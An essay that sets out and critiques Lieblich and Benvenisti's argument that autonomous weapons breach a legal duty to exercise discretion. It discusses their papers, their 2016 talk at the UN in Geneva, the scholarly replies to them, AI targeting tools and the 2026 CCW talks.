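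Anyone who expected the technology to improve could reject the first half of that argument. Lieblich and Benvenisti thought this was a general weakness of the debate. They wrote that many people felt machines should not decide to kill, but that the explanations were "rather unsatisfying". Some participants judged the weapons by their likely results. Others would prohibit them even if the results were good, but Lieblich thought they had not explained why ideas such as due process should apply in war. These criticisms are the closest either man has come to explaining why they took up the subject.

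### Five versions

They presented their first paper at a workshop at the European University Institute in Florence on 25 April 2014, about three weeks before the first CCW meeting. The workshop had the same title as the Cambridge University Press collection that later included their chapter.

| Date | Title | Form |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | "A Regulatory Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems" | Joint workshop paper, Florence |
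| September 2014 | "An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems" | Joint draft, posted online |
| April 2016 | "Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion" | Talk by Lieblich, Geneva |
| August 2016 | "The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare: Why Autonomous Weapons Systems are Unlawful" | Joint chapter, Cambridge University Press |
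| 2016 | "Autonomous Weapons and the Problem of Bound Discretion" | Joint article in Hebrew, *Tel Aviv University Law Review* |

The University of Cambridge lists the Hebrew article in English as *Robot Warfare and the Problem of Bound Discretion* and dates it to January 2016, but Lieblich still called it forthcoming that April. Discretion is bound when a rule or program fixes a decision in advance, so that nobody considers the particular case. Lieblich also contributed to a volume of expert papers in 2017 but does not list it on his curriculum vitae.

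The claim became stronger between 2014 and 2016. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014) named two principles in the abstract of their draft, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. These were the duty to exercise discretion, which requires an official to consider each case on its facts before acting, and the right to due process, which requires an authority to treat people fairly before taking away their rights. They wrote there that handing decisions to computers would compromise both principles, but not that the weapons were unlawful. They also applied the analysis "mainly" to advanced militaries fighting armed groups among civilians.

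By 2016 Benvenisti and Lieblich had put "unlawful" in the title and made discretion the chief principle in the new abstract. This change was probably wise, because due process is an awkward standard for a battlefield. A soldier cannot give an enemy a hearing before firing, but a commander can at least consider whom the attack will hit. Lieblich still used due process in Geneva to help explain when a killing in war is "arbitrary" under human rights law.

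The other change concerns enemy soldiers. If the argument protects only civilians, an army can answer that it will use autonomous weapons only in places without civilians, such as deserts or the open sea. Lieblich (2016) addressed this in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*. The law has traditionally allowed an army to attack enemy soldiers simply because they are soldiers, but he argued that the moral reason for this is the threat they are presumed to pose, so someone still has to judge whether, for example, a particular soldier is out of the fight.

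He said only that the duty to exercise discretion "might apply" to enemy troops. The word "unlawful" in the chapter's title is therefore better justified for civilians than for soldiers. The abstract of the 2014 draft presented the argument as mainly about asymmetric wars, though the draft itself may already have discussed soldiers.

### At the United Nations

Lieblich gave his talk on 14 April 2016 at the third CCW expert meeting, a five-day session chaired by Germany's ambassador, Michael Biontino. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the meeting was informal and could do no more than recommend further work to a conference later that year, and it had to agree on any recommendations by consensus.

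Lieblich adapted the argument to phrases the diplomats were already using. Many wanted "meaningful human control" over weapons, and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". Lieblich said that neither phrase was clear on its own. He read both to mean that people must make the final targeting decision whenever human lives are affected. A state could accept this reading without a new treaty, although it would give the American phrase a much stricter meaning than the directive did.

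Acheson (2016), in *Out from the shadows*, covered that day's sessions for a disarmament newsletter and mentioned Lieblich only once, for a concern he shared with Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Both worried about what would happen if police used a weapon programmed for war. Policing was a side issue in Lieblich's paper, raised in a discussion of armed rescue robots. Acheson was arguing for a ban and had reason to pick out whatever supported one, so the article is weak evidence of how the diplomats received the talk's argument about discretion.

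## Why do Lieblich and Benvenisti say autonomous weapons are unlawful, and are they right?

Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that an army must consider each person it is about to attack, and that an autonomous weapon cannot do this because it only carries out choices people made earlier. This is a good reason to keep people in control wherever civilians are present and circumstances change, but it does not show that existing law already forbids autonomous weapons everywhere. The claim that these weapons only carry out earlier human choices was also easier to defend in 2016 than it is now.

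### How the argument works

Lieblich told the diplomats in Geneva that modern war is largely an exercise of state power over individuals. Under the Lieber Code, which the US government issued to its armies in 1863, citizens of a hostile state counted as part of the enemy and had to expect the hardships of war. Lieblich thought this view was perhaps defensible when most wars were between states of similar strength, but not in asymmetric conflicts, where the stronger army has power over the other side's civilians.

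He argued that whoever holds such power has the same duty to exercise discretion as an official in peacetime. He cited *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, a 1970 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, for the rule against deciding in advance. A ministry had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and British Oxygen wanted grants for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The judges allowed the ministry to have such a rule, as long as officials still listened to anyone with something new to say. So officials can follow a firm rule and still exercise discretion, as long as they can still make exceptions.

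Lieblich gave two reasons for the duty. One is that respect for a person requires an official to consider her particular case. The other is that nobody can foresee every situation, so officials who adjust to the facts will make better decisions over time than those who follow a fixed rule. He thought autonomous weapons would conflict with both, because they would make life-and-death decisions in war, which is extremely complex.

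He found an IHL basis for the duty in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. He read this as a duty to keep exercising discretion from the planning of an attack until the last moment before someone pulls the trigger. Another part of the article supports him on timing, because it requires an army to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the Red Cross regards constant care as customary law, which binds them anyway.

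When a weapon is autonomous, no human exercises discretion at that last moment. Lieblich said the machine cannot exercise it either, because it lacks human-like metacognition, the capacity to examine its own reasoning. It can only apply its program, so its discretion is bound. He concluded that such weapons must not make final targeting decisions as long as they lack "true" discretion.

The argument is weakest where it moves from administrative law to the law of war. Lieblich wrote that constant care is "reminiscent" of the duty to exercise discretion, but a resemblance does not prove that states accepted the duty when they agreed to the protocol. He also argued that a state may not subject enemy civilians to something it would never do to its own. His example was a 1995 European directive that gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by computer. But the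 directive did not cover defence or state security, so it is poor evidence of what European states would accept in war.

Even lawyers who share his conclusion doubt that existing law supports it. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) opposed weapons that attack without meaningful human control, but found it difficult to say that IHL now prohibits them. They saw more support in human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said in General Comment 36 that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation without first establishing that their use conforms with the right to life. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledged that the committee raised difficult questions about the weapons without answering them, and they would prefer new rules.

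### A surrender after launch

Suppose that at six in the morning a commander launches a drone to search a valley and attack any enemy fighters it finds. Its software looks for people carrying rifles. At nine the fighters agree by radio with the commander's headquarters to surrender, and set out on foot to hand in their rifles at a village school. The drone finds them on the road, still carrying their rifles, and kills them.

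The software worked as intended, but nobody thought about these men at nine, when they had already surrendered. The commander had thought only about enemy fighters in general, at six. Soldiers watching the same road could have heard the news by radio or wondered why the men were walking in the open.

A machine would have a much easier task if the men had dropped their rifles and raised their hands. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, points out that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and does not require the other side to guess at secret intentions. The article adds that machines can reliably recognise the usual signals, and that some already do. Lieblich's argument is therefore strongest when soldiers surrender in ways that nobody planned for.

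### The objections he answered

Defenders of autonomous weapons say that people have already exercised discretion by the time a drone takes off. The programmers decided what it should attack, and the commander decided where to send it. Lieblich replied that the programmers made their decisions too early, since the duty to exercise discretion applies in real time.

He argued that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon faces a dilemma. If she cannot predict what the weapon will do, she has not really decided who will die. If she can predict it exactly, the weapon is too simple to comply with IHL. The second claim is too strong. A missile that homes in on military radar is simple and predictable, but it may be sophisticated enough to comply with IHL if she fires it at a warship far out at sea.

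She might also be able to call the drone back. Lieblich said that a weapon people can significantly adjust until the last minute is possibly not autonomous. The US Department of Defense uses a wider definition, which includes weapons that a supervisor can override. His argument may therefore not apply to some weapons that the department calls autonomous, at least if the supervisor is watching and has time to intervene.

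Programmers could also set the weapon to freeze in situations it cannot resolve. Lieblich answered that recognising a situation as complex already takes discretion. His answer is only partly convincing, because programmers can use a crude rule, such as holding fire whenever anyone unarmed is in view, and accept that the weapon will often miss opportunities to attack. But a crude rule would not have saved the men in the valley, because nothing in the drone's view indicated a difficult situation.

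Bullets and artillery shells raise a different problem for Lieblich, since nobody can reconsider after firing them. He replied that circumstances are very unlikely to change before they land, whereas an autonomous weapon may operate for a long time. On this reasoning, the length of the delay matters more than whether the weapon contains a computer. The objection would therefore also apply to a cruise missile that nobody can redirect, which may fly for over an hour. It would be weaker against an automatic gun that defends a ship from incoming missiles, because the gun acts within seconds and Lieblich required human decisions only where lives are affected.

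Lieblich accepted the comparison between autonomous weapons and landmines, which can wait for years, and suggested that mines may be indiscriminate precisely because they bind discretion. He added that commanders know mines are stupid and limit their use accordingly, but may trust a weapon that seems intelligent and stop thinking for themselves. He supported this prediction with research showing that people rely heavily on computers' decisions when they can.

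He also considered a robot sent to rescue people from a dangerous area. He said it should not kill to save itself, because that would be killing to defend property. It might in theory be allowed to kill an attacker to save the person it was rescuing, but recognising that situation would take considerable discretion.

The last objection is that no discretion is necessary where only enemy soldiers are present. Besides the difficulty of knowing who is out of the fight, Lieblich pointed to a growing debate about whether armies must capture enemies rather than kill them when they can. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court required this for civilians who take part in fighting. Some scholars would extend the duty to soldiers, but others, including Michael Schmitt, disagree. Lieblich also doubted that battlefields without civilians are common enough to matter. Even if they are rare, a state could still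 use autonomous weapons there, and his case for banning that use depends on a duty towards soldiers that he said only "might" apply.

### Do soldiers have this discretion?

In *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, Bassok (2020) replied that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand what an order is. He drew on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an order as a reason to act without weighing the other reasons yourself. An army gives orders so that each soldier does not have to repeat the commander's deliberations. Soldiers must refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, and Bassok thinks they recognise these by emotion, without applying the tests of administrative law.

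Bassok also asked what would happen if military lawyers approved every order in advance. Lieblich and Benvenisti would then have to say that soldiers and machines no longer differ. He thinks they would still differ, because a soldier can be horrified by an order that lawyers have cleared. In an earlier chapter, *Missing in Action* (2016), he had warned that soldiers are more likely to carry out some manifestly unlawful orders when lawyers approve operations and soldiers no longer see the battlefield directly.

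Bassok is right that a private does not repeat the commander's legal analysis. But a soldier ordered to attack armed men in a valley must still hold his fire if they surrender. He therefore needs some discretion, though much less than an official deciding on a grant. This helps the defenders of autonomous weapons, because a machine may learn to recognize a surrender long before it can judge whether a whole attack is justified.

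### Are people any better at it?

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer in Copenhagen, has attacked the belief that human judgement makes war more humane. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) also argued that machines only execute targeting rules that people have set, so a person has always made the decision to kill. Lieblich could agree with all of this, because his objection is that the person made the decision too early.

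Heller's other argument is more damaging. He cited decades of psychological research on how bias, exhaustion and fear distort people's decisions, especially in combat. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), his rejoinder to other critics, would allow an autonomous weapon only where it can comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers can, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. He thought machines might soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. He also accepted that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

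This test raises a problem for Lieblich's second reason for the duty. He had said that one good result proves little, because the quality of decisions over time is what matters. But an army could also compare machines and soldiers over time. If the machines kept killing fewer civilians by mistake, the concern for better decisions would be a reason to use them.

Lieblich would then have only the first reason, respect for the person. He would have to say that an army should accept more civilian deaths so that a human being considers each one. In Geneva he had criticised other opponents of autonomous weapons for having to defend that position. He had presented his approach as a middle way between judging the weapons by their results and rejecting them on principle, but it is a middle way only while people make better decisions than machines. Nobody has shown that machines can do better in the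 complicated wars among civilians that he had in mind, so his argument remains reasonable there for now.

### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky tried to find an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold even if machines followed the law better than people do. They listed Lieblich and Benvenisti among those who think human reflection is necessary to justify killing. But they found it unclear why a soldier's decision to make a lawful attack differs morally from the decisions of the people who programmed and launched a weapon to make the same attack.

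The difference they proposed is that a soldier can choose not to shoot. IHL permits attacks on enemy soldiers but never requires them. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell refrained from shooting an enemy running along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, so a machine built to attack every lawful target would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky feared that such machines would always use all the force the law allows.

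This point applies to enemy soldiers, where Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument is weakest. It is less persuasive against weapons fired from far away. As Heller pointed out, many objections to autonomous weapons assume that soldiers still kill mostly face to face. A gunner ten miles away would not have seen the trousers, but somebody would still have chosen to fire at that moment.

Shany and Shereshevsky accepted that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh their objection, and that engineers might build weapons that imitate human restraint. But they saw few signs that states planned to build such weapons.

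### Machines that learn

In 2016 Lieblich described autonomous weapons as running on "pre-programmed algorithms". That is a poor description of much current software. To teach a system to recognise tanks, engineers show it thousands of pictures instead of writing a rule for what a tank looks like, and the system adjusts its internal settings until it labels the pictures correctly.

A commander will find it even harder to foresee what such a system will do, which strengthens Lieblich's answer to people who say the commander exercised the discretion. But the system also responds to details of the scene, so it is harder to argue that the weapon does not consider the individual at all. Engineers normally finish training the system before launch, so its standards are usually still fixed by then.

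The claim about metacognition is easier to challenge. Lieblich did not say how to test for it. If it means checking one's own reasoning for mistakes, AI language models already do this to some extent, though they also make mistakes with complete confidence. If it means conscious reflection, no accepted test exists. The software in a small attack drone is usually far simpler than a language model, so the premise probably still holds for most weapons in use. But Lieblich had objected that better technology could always overturn other people's practical arguments against autonomous weapons, and it could overturn his too. To avoid this, he would need to show that only a human being can give another the respect he describes.

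### Tools that recommend targets

Armies already use AI to suggest whom or what to attack. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems generate lists of targets in Gaza. These tools are not autonomous weapons, and they technically meet Lieblich's requirement that a human make the final decision to strike.

They may still breach the duty behind it. In administrative law, an official who signs whatever an adviser puts in front of him has not exercised discretion. An officer who approves a long list of names without examining any of them is in much the same position. Lieblich's warning about commanders who trust clever weapons also applies here. If his argument is correct, an army must give its officers enough time and information to reject a recommendation.

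Shany and Shereshevsky drew a firmer line between autonomous weapons and recommendation tools, at least on human dignity, because a person using a recommendation tool can still decline to attack. Heller thought it was an open question whether the tools improve human decisions, and warned that people can trust an accurate machine too little or a bad one too much. Both points are fair, but neither resolves the worry about officers who have no time to think.

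### The talks in Geneva

States have still not agreed on binding rules. The CCW's review conference in November 2026 ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of that year.

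Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text changed overnight. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and the final text also omitted a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Because the CCW works by consensus, any one country can also block the next step.

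During the week, some delegations wanted the new instrument mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law. Lieblich and Benvenisti would say that existing law already requires a person to make the final decision. The United States also relies on existing law but, according to Shany and Shereshevsky, reads it as allowing fully autonomous weapons. An agreement to restate the law would therefore not settle whether a person must make the final decision.
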